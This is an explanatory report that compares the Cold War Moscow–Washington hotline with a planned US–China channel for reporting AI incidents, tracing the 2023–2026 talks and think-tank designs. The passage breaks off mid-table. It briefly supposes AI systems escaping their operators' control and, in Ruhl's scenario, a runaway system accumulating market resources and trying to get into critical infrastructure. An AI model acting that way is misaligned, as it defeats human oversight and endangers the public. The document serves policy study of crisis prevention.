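# The Moscow–Washington hotline as a model for US–China AI crisis communication

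## What was the Moscow–Washington hotline, and what did it achieve?

A hotline is a direct communication link between governments, kept ready for use in a crisis. The best known is the Moscow–Washington hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed in principle to create a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents, such as a system escaping its operators' control. A ChinaTechNews article, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), described the planned channel as "nuclear-hotline-style". How much we can expect from a channel like that depends on what the original hotline did, and its record is more limited than its fame suggests.

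### The delays of October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, President John Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had no direct way to reach each other. Their letters went through embassies, where staff translated them, encoded them and telegraphed them home for others to decode. For example, a messenger brought Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 in the afternoon. The embassy's translation reached the White House at 9:15 that evening, Washington time, about eleven and a half hours later.

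The Soviet embassy in Washington was no better off. It sent its telegrams home through Western Union, a commercial telegraph company, and relied on a messenger to carry them to the office. Embassy officials later recalled that they could only pray he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. By 28 October Khrushchev was replying over the radio to save time. Kennedy answered the broadcast before the official text reached him, as he explained in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962).

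Slow messages also left each side guessing. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), a history of such links, recounts that Kennedy's advisers at one point held two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to base decisions on speculation about what Moscow wanted. The fear was inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side misreads an accident or a limited act as a deliberate attack. An American working paper of December 1962 warned that in a crisis a government might mistake an unauthorised act for a planned one and respond quickly and out of all proportion.

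### The 1963 memorandum and its technology

That working paper, which the United States submitted to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee, included a proposal for a direct link between the two heads of government. The idea had been around since at least 1958 without result, but the Soviet Union surprised Washington by accepting it on 5 April 1963. The two delegations signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva on 20 June, and the hotline, officially the Direct Communications Link, opened on 30 August. Miller calls the memorandum the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries, but it was a confidence-building measure, meaning a step, such as advance notice or information exchange, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons or capabilities.

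The hotline was a pair of teletype circuits, which carry typed text, not the red telephone many people imagine. The main circuit was a cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup, according to the reference page *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. A farmer in Finland accidentally ploughed through the cable in 1965, which showed why a backup was sensible.

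Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translated. For this purpose, each government gave the other four sets of equipment and a year's spare parts, free of charge. The Soviet Union also bought four sets of encoding equipment from the United States. Each government prepared the keying tapes for the messages it would send and gave them to the other's embassy in its own capital, so neither had to rely on the other's keys to encrypt its outgoing messages.

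Each government also agreed to keep the link working continuously and to deliver messages to its leader promptly. The memorandum set no timetable for tests and left operating routines to agencies that the two sides would name. A related line connects centres that the two countries created in 1987 for routine notifications. Staff there test the connection with human contact every two hours, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023).

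Today in History's *Red Phone Connects Superpowers*, a popular account, says the hotline used text rather than speech because spoken words could cause misunderstanding or inflame emotions. The explanation is plausible, and officials' later use of the line supports it. A written message gave translators an exact text to check and gave a leader time to consult before answering.

Later upgrades kept the hotline a written channel. A September 1971 agreement added satellite circuits, which began operating in 1978. Its annex, *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, required the old circuits to stay in service until the new ones worked and both sides agreed to drop the old ones. The *Agreement Between the United States of America* (1984) added facsimile, which was much faster than teletype and could carry maps and charts. Since January 2008 the two governments have also been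 able to exchange email over a dedicated computer network.

### The Six-Day War, June 1967

*Hot Line*, a page on The Liberty Incident, a website about the American ship USS Liberty, reports that the leaders exchanged only New Year greetings over the link for nearly four years. On 5 June 1967, war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet Union backed the Arab states and the United States backed Israel, and both powers had reason to fear that the states they backed would draw them into fighting each other.

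The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote first, and his message arrived at 7:59 a.m. Washington time. It was the first substantive message in the line's history, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Kosygin wanted an immediate end to the fighting and urged President Lyndon Johnson to use American influence on Israel. Johnson answered within the hour, according to the Johnson Library's page on the *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ* (1967). The two men exchanged 20 messages in six days.

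The exchange began clumsily. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had to have the line extended to the White House. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, was in the room for much of the exchange and recalled it the following year in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He said the Russians asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine. American operators asked their Moscow counterparts how to address Kosygin, were told "Comrade Kosygin", and addressed Johnson's first message that way. Some on the Soviet side wondered whether the president was mocking them.

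The line served its intended purpose on 8 June, when Israeli forces torpedoed the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the United States sent aircraft towards the scene. Soviet observers could have mistaken this for an American entry into the war. Over the line, Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and where the aircraft were going. Kosygin acknowledged the message and passed the information to President Nasser of Egypt, according to State Department records reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library. Thompson thought this was the right use of the line, "to prevent a danger of war arising out of misunderstanding", and that it made a big impression on the Russians.

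Two days later, as Israel advanced in Syria, Kosygin warned over the hotline that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would act, by military means if necessary. Thompson checked the Russian original to confirm that it contained the words "including military". The U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* shows how much faster communication had become since the Cuban missile crisis. Moscow sent the message at 8:48 a.m., and Johnson had a translation at 9:05. The next two Soviet messages that morning took 21 and 12 minutes.

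Johnson approved a reply at 9:30. Thompson remembered it as calm and reasoned, although some in the room had worried that too polite an answer would look like backing down. Johnson also used the Sixth Fleet to send Moscow a message. While he was out of the room, McNamara had suggested turning the fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, and Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the move at once. Johnson told McNamara to go ahead, as Helms recalled in Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*.

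The danger ended mostly because of events in Syria, where Israel had taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Johnson's advisers learned from the televised proceedings of the UN Security Council that Israel considered the ceasefire to be in effect, and they included this in his next message. The hotline helped Moscow hear the news directly from Johnson. It would be hard to argue that the hotline brought about the ceasefire, and Miller concludes that it made the crisis worse at one critical moment.

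### Other recorded uses

The publicly known later uses look more like the threat of 10 June than the notice about the *Liberty*. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger, then Richard Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message that he said was meant "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he used the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to send the toughest message of his presidency. In October 2016 Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin against disrupting the US election through hacking, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

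A warning can still be useful to the side that receives it, because it shows what the other government cares about. But none of these cases involved an accident that somebody needed to explain. There was also a period of rising tension, in the weeks before June 1967, when neither leader used the line. Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, two scholars whom Miller cites, read this as a sign that Moscow was not then interested in calming the situation.

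### What the two sides had to report

The 1963 memorandum set up the line for use in an "emergency" but did not define the word, leaving leaders to judge when to use it. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), usually known as the Accidents Measures Agreement, gave the line a more specific purpose. It came out of the first strategic arms talks, and the two governments signed it on the same day as the agreement to upgrade the line to satellite. Its central articles specify what each government must do in particular situations.

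| Article | Event | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war | Notify the other side immediately; the weapon's owner must try to make it harmless or destroy it |
| 3 | Missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or show signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war | Notify immediately |
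| 4 | A planned missile launch beyond national territory in the other side's direction | Notify in advance |
| 5 | Other unexplained nuclear incidents | Act so as to reduce the chance of misinterpretation; each side may inform the other or ask for information |

Under Article 6 the Direct Communications Link is the primary means for anything urgent. Less urgent notices may go through ordinary diplomatic channels.

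The duty to give notice of a missile launch towards the other country is firmer than the duties in Articles 2 and 3, because a launch is a physical fact and a government knows in advance whether it plans one. Articles 2 and 3 apply only if the event "could create" a risk of war, and the government that has suffered the accident makes that judgement, when it may prefer to say nothing. The agreement has no means of verification and no penalty for silence. Even so, it spared the two sides an argument during a crisis about whether the other was entitled to know about a stray warhead or a strange radar signal.

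### How good is the evidence?

Only the 1967 exchange can be studied closely, because most of the other traffic remains secret. Memoirs are a poor substitute, since officials chose which episodes to tell. We also can't rerun a crisis without the line to see what difference it made. Even in 1967, the two governments had another way to communicate. On the morning of 5 June, the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, wrote to the Soviet foreign minister more than two hours before Kosygin's first hotline message arrived. A hotline is also easier to agree on when both sides already want to avoid war, and that wish may explain the peace just as well as the line does.

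Speed also had drawbacks. On 6 June Johnson proposed a ceasefire with a withdrawal of forces. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply, and in the meantime the Soviet delegate at the United Nations accepted a ceasefire without withdrawal. Thompson believed Kosygin then wanted to back away from those terms. Simon and Simon found that in the same crisis the leaders overlooked a significant meeting between diplomats because the hotline had moved faster than other channels.

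The hotline has never been needed for its most consequential use, limiting or stopping a nuclear war that has already begun. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought this was the strongest reason to have a hotline, because two governments that wanted to stop fighting would need a way to tell each other. But a Harvard group warned in 1983 that the link might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and the defence scholar Desmond Ball came to a similar view in 1991. Both judgements are old, and the current specifications are not public.

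Supporters mostly argue for the hotline without proof that it has worked. Miller treats it as an inexpensive precaution. Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept that the contribution of the risk reduction centres is hard to measure, but argue that the centres have proved their worth. More than a dozen other hotline agreements have followed, including a US–China one in 1998, but governments may agree to an inexpensive and prestigious link without much evidence that it works. The 1967 record does support the narrower claim that the line cut the delivery time of a leader's message from hours to minutes, and that at least once one side used it to explain a military movement before the other could misread it.

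### The conditions behind its successes

The notice about the *Liberty* worked because Johnson commanded the aircraft, knew why they were flying and could have recalled them. He was much less convincing about Israel, whose forces he did not command, and Kosygin complained that what Johnson told him about the fighting in Syria "is not borne out". A line between two leaders works best when they control the dangerous things themselves, as they did nuclear weapons.

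The hotline also depended on a crisis that had frightened both sides. The proposal failed in 1958 but succeeded within months of the Cuban missile crisis, although the technology had changed little. By 1971, the two sides also knew what kind of event they feared. Both operated missiles and warning radars, so both could imagine an accidental launch or a false alarm and address it in an agreement.

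Finally, a hotline needs someone to answer it. A Chatham House report on nuclear near-misses, which Miller quotes, holds that hotlines work only if each side trusts the person at the other end to want the crisis resolved. That claim seems a little too strong for 1967, when trust was scarce and the messages still got through. But Kosygin did want to know that Johnson was at the machine, and Johnson came down to the Situation Room.

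## What have the United States and China agreed about AI and crisis communication?

In September 2026, after nearly three years of intermittent talks, the United States and China agreed to create an incident channel through which one government can tell the other of an AI incident. The two governments have published no agreed definition of an AI incident, but broadly it is an event in which an AI system malfunctions, escapes its operators' control, is stolen or is misused, with serious effects. They have made public only a few short statements about AI. None of these is a treaty, and they have little of the detail of the US–Soviet agreements of 1963 and 1971.

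### Woodside and Geneva, 2023–2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks about the risks of advanced AI. They did not announce a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command and control, although the South China Morning Post had reported beforehand that they would make one. Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems a state uses to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. The two presidents also agreed to resume high-level military contacts, which China had cut off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

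The AI talks took place in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology specialists, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, the diplomat in charge of North American affairs at China's foreign ministry, led the Chinese one. In *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*, an article for the state newspaper China Daily, Xu and Yang (2024) reported that both sides called the meeting "constructive". Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-American Studies in Washington told the newspaper that the meeting had opened a channel for communication. That was true in the loose sense that officials had now met, but they set up no standing link and announced no date for a second round.

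In Geneva, the American delegation wanted to discuss safety and raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, especially the export limits on advanced chips. The US government had said beforehand that it would not negotiate over those limits and that it expected no joint result. Neither side could offer much that the other wanted, and there was no second meeting before Biden left office in January 2025.

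### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

The most specific result of the Biden years came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly. China's account included the commitment on human control in closely matching language, so there was no dispute afterwards about whether Xi had agreed to it.

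The statement did not create a communication channel or require either government to notify the other of anything, so it is separate from the "AI hotline" that some articles discuss alongside it.

The commitment is also narrow. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information and advice that feed into that decision. Suppose an AI system that analyses satellite data wrongly reports a missile attack. A second system ranks the possible responses, and a president with ten minutes to decide picks the top one. This would not break the Lima commitment, because a human made the decision, even though AI supplied both the false warning and the ranking. Militaries have the most reason to use AI for early warning and decision support, because these tasks involve large amounts of data and very little time. The commitment also leaves out conventional weapons, apart from the general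 language about prudence.

The United States had already made a broader commitment of its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. The Lima statement does not cover actions that inform the decision. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic and that AI might bring benefits there as well as risks. It recommends that the two countries look for red lines both could accept.

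The statement also has no legal force. The leaders signed nothing, and each government described the same understanding in its own summary of the meeting. The statement does not define "human control" or include any means of verification. Verification would be hard to design because inspectors, who can count missiles, would struggle to establish how much a foreign general relies on a piece of software.

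Critics can therefore argue that neither government gave anything up by making the promise, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Supporters point out that American officials had publicly asked China and Russia to make this commitment in May 2024, after the United States, Britain and France had made it. In July, China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. It was unusual for Xi to agree to any statement about nuclear weapons four months later.

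The critics seem right that the statement had little practical effect, since it changed no weapon or procedure that we know of. Its value is mostly diplomatic, because it showed that the two leaders could agree on a limit for military AI even while their nuclear talks were frozen, and it gave later negotiators agreed wording to build on.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Donald Trump's administration at first had little interest in continuing the talks. One official involved in the handover from Biden urged the incoming team to continue them but found its attitude "far more laissez-faire", according to the newspaper report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

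That changed in the spring of 2026, in the weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing. Officials told the newspaper that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic, had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. A senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it had in many other areas. The link to Mythos rests on unnamed officials' accounts, but the timing fits. The Moscow–Washington hotline also followed a scare, the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, though that was more frightening than anything about Mythos.

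During Trump's visit from 13 to 15 May, the two presidents agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, announced the agreement on 19 May, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two sides would work out best practices to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. The purpose he described at that stage was to guard against third parties, such as terrorist groups or criminal gangs, and had little to do with crises between governments.

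### The Washington summit, September 2026

The dialogue took four months to begin. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's autumn visit to Washington. They met in New York on 20 September, during trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, led the American side, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

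Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the AI part of the meeting in a single sentence. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, the officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported for Axios that Bessent concentrated on creating the channel.

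China's commerce ministry then described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade consultations are an unusual setting for a crisis channel, since disarmament delegations negotiated the 1963 hotline, and security officials and diplomats had handled AI at Geneva. But trade officials already had a working relationship and regular meetings, which the AI talks could use.

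Xi and Trump discussed AI at the White House on 24 September. Xi said that the two countries were competitors in AI but had more reason to cooperate, and that they should work together to guard against its misuse and keep it under human control. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. Both remarks appear in a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026).

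The agreement followed within two days. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on Friday 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. AI is seventh on the Chinese list, between drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The two governments issued no joint text, but their versions, both reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, are very close.

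| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
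| Channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, a term that does not imply any particular level of capability. The White House said the two leaders agreed to use it, but the Chinese text has "AI" throughout. *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded by saying China "respects the U.S. formulation". Three days after the summit communiqués, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in US government use, according to another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026).

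This could cause trouble if the two sides ever argue about what the channel covers. Most specialists use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could claim that the system involved was not superintelligent. Neither government has shown any sign of reading the agreement this way. The difference between "by" and "in" November matters less, although the Chinese version sets a slightly firmer date.

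The Chinese text also has a paragraph outside the eight numbered items, in which the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The two defence ministries already have their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, which they agreed on in 2008. The memorandum and the incident channel are separate undertakings, and the public texts do not connect them. It is unclear, for instance, which would apply if an AI-controlled military drone strayed across a border.

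Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms were an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders. The AP report, published by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs at the summit.

### Bessent's description of the channel

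Bessent gave the fullest official account of the dialogue so far in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he described the channel as a direct one for alerting each other to serious incidents.

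This purpose is much closer to the hotline's than the one Bessent had described in May, which was to keep models away from criminals. The two governments can work on that problem slowly, but preventing a misunderstanding between them may require a message within the hour. His use of "serious" also suggests a notification threshold, an agreed level of seriousness above which each side must report an incident to the other. The September texts refer only to "incidents", and Bessent's speech does not amend them.

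Bessent also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. President Trump had shown one limit to the cooperation in September, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

### The Shenzhen meeting, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that American restrictions on AI chips were causing fresh friction at the time. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

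The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

If his account is accurate, this goes well beyond the Lima statement, because it covers conventional weapons. But the two halves of his description set different standards. A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile appears to break the first rule, because no human is involved at that moment. The second rule allows it unless shooting down one missile counts as a major action. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, since a person who presses a button on a computer's advice is involved but may not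 be in control.

Another reason the understanding is harder to rely on than the Lima statement is that its wording comes from one American official's recollection on television, whereas both governments put the 2024 commitment in their official accounts. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

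### Is the channel operating?

The channel has probably not opened yet. On 10 November Bessent described it as one that Washington and Beijing were still building, according to a second Chinese-language report, Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). News reports up to early December give no sign that it has opened or that the dialogue held the exchange promised for November, though either could have happened quietly. Officials might also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue.

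Trump and Xi will probably meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami. Most of the unfinished business from Shenzhen concerns trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Miami would be an obvious place to announce details of the channel if the two governments have them ready.

### What the public texts leave open

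As Berkowitz noted the day after the White House announcement, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Bessent's later remarks did not settle this, and researchers and legislators have put forward designs of their own. The official texts are silent on at least four practical matters:

- Neither government has named an operator. Bessent's treasury led the negotiations, but a finance ministry is an unlikely place for a round-the-clock watch, and the message might have to reach a military commander or a president.
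- There is no notification threshold. Bessent complained after Shenzhen of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, and the texts give no guidance on whether Beijing should report such an attack, or whether it counts as an incident at all.
- Nobody has set a response time, or even required prompt delivery, as the 1963 memorandum did.
- Unlike the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, the texts contain no duties after an alert. Washington and Beijing have not said whether a government that reports a runaway AI system must try to shut it down, answer questions about it or send a second message when the danger is over.

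## How would an AI incident channel work, according to those who propose one?

Researchers began designing an incident channel more than two years before the two governments agreed to create one. Their proposals cover much of what the official texts leave open, including who is at each end of the line, what each side reports and how quickly, and what happens after an alert. The proposals are best judged as confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026) makes the same point in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* about the official channel, which would not restrain either country's AI development and has no means of enforcement.

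### Ruhl's AI hotline

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, proposed two options in June 2024, three weeks after the Geneva talks. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) wrote that the two governments could either build a dedicated line for incidents involving civilian or military AI or explicitly agree to discuss such incidents on their existing lines, the Beijing–Washington hotline of 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link of 2008.

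He also suggested an AI version of the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, which required notice of some missile launches. The AI version could require each country to notify the other of major training runs, in which a developer builds a new AI model, and of new military systems that use AI. He noted that a 2023 executive order already required American companies to notify the US government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the United States would now need new domestic rules before it could promise such notices to China.

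Ruhl described two situations in which the line might help. In one, American drones malfunction in the South China Sea, and the US military wants the Chinese military to know that the drones' behaviour is unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI laboratory in a third country has trained an advanced system that is accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing calls Washington, and the two governments may have only minutes to act together.

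An officer who knows where the drones are can handle the first of these calls, but the second needs engineers who understand the model and officials who can get it shut down. Ruhl did not specify who would staff the line.

### What CNAS and Brookings recommended

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on military AI and crisis risk, has mainly recommended rules and talks. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces. They mentioned a hotline only in brackets, as something the agreement might include.

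CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) recommended negotiating risk-reduction measures on military AI and continuing to pursue general crisis-management arrangements with China. Co-author Jacob Stokes made more specific suggestions in his 2024 testimony to a congressional commission, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*. He suggested that the two countries could use early talks to rank military uses of AI by risk, exchange selected information about testing, and discuss how to keep humans in the loop for actions related to nuclear weapons.

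Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, wrote CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), about drones at sea and in the air. He recommended that the United States first declare its own rules for them, then negotiate small additions to existing US–China agreements, and only later try for something more comprehensive. His idea most relevant to an incident channel is a way to signal that a drone is out of control. Ruhl disclosed that he manages the fund that paid for this work. The grant was $100,000, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. At a workshop for the project, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours thinking about such measures that day than on all previous days combined.

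In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (CNAS, 2026), published shortly before the Beijing summit, Stokes and Daniel Remler called for working-level talks. They wanted each side to be able to tell an accident from an intended use, for example when an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target. An incident channel would have to deal with the same problem, but Stokes and Remler proposed preparing for it through discussion and, eventually, shared norms.

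Work at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, has also focused on talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want a modest exchange of technical best practices, with no negotiated agreement and with export controls off the agenda. They want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts. Kyle Chan, a China expert at Brookings, hoped the May 2026 summit would reopen official contact, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* separates measures that make a military AI crisis less likely from those that limit the harm if one happens. The first group includes confidence-building measures that improve communication, a much broader category than a hotline.

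Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the United States and China start by comparing how they test models for extreme risks, including how they organise "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. He would keep some things secret, such as the prompts testers use to make a model disclose sensitive data.

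This sort of groundwork would help an incident channel, because a government that knows how the other side tests its drones has more reason to believe a message that one has malfunctioned.

### The designs of 2026

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published one of the more detailed designs, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, after the Beijing summit in May. They argue that the existing lines fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. A call on the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice. The people on existing lines lack the specialised knowledge to explain what an AI system is doing or judge how much it matters. The two governments share no definitions or procedures for AI incidents, and political quarrels have disrupted their contacts before.

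The proposed channel would connect civilian agencies, because its proponents think military contacts are especially vulnerable to quarrels between the two countries. On the American side, the State Department could lead, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Technical staff would receive notices directly, without waiting for them to go up the political chain.

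Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This sets a fairly high threshold for notification. A stolen model that nobody had yet used might not meet it, although they cite the theft and uncontrolled spread of a model as a reason for having the channel.

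The two sides would notify each other of incidents voluntarily and exchange only technical facts. They would not use the channel for attribution, which means working out who or what caused an event and whether it was intended. They would also handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere, though this rule may be hard to follow in the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows whether a state was responsible. To keep the line working, they would also use it for routine exchanges between emergencies.

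A second IAPS design puts the alert inside a permanent set of meetings. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, give their standing dialogue four functions:

- Agree on definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
- Share information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
- Set procedures for notifying each other of an incident.
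- Consult after an incident and review what happened.

Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group. Its subgroups would bring in technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists from both the military and civilian sides. Communication about military AI in the physical world, such as drones, would go through existing defence channels adapted for the purpose. The two IAPS designs are compatible, since Elmgren and Koh think their channel could be part of an official dialogue or run alongside it.

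Three weeks before the Washington summit, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Beijing research centre Tsinghua CISS, proposed a smaller first step in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Relevant agencies in each country would designate emergency contact points for AI, which could grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. The contact points might cover major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models, serious AI-enabled cyber events, large failures of critical infrastructure and newly found vulnerabilities. This list is wider than Elmgren and Koh's definition allows, because a vulnerability can be worth reporting before it has endangered anyone.

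Xiao begins with contact points partly because of what she calls an "expertise-authority gap". Companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. She also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a dialogue, which Washington may well see as a condition for talking. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported later that month that experts saw potential for managing crises through designated communication protocols, an idea close to hers.

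The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, emphasises regular contact. Its cybersecurity specialist Steve Kelly travelled to China in the spring with Elmgren and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network to discuss loss of control over AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. After the September summit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments needed to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. This habit is useful because operators who exchange routine messages every week will find out that a number has changed or that a translation is unclear.

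On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called for a secure US–China channel modelled on the Moscow–Washington hotline, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). The two countries would use it when a major malfunction, a loss of control over an autonomous system or another serious incident threatened either country's security. Her proposal is part of a six-point framework that would also require independent safety audits before developers release the most dangerous kinds of model. The framework is not legislation, and Congress or the administration would have to act on it.

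### The institutions they would copy

The proposals draw on four older arrangements, which work in quite different ways.

| Model | Who communicates | What they communicate | Who draws on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | National leaders | Messages in an emergency, in their own words | Ruhl; Cantwell |
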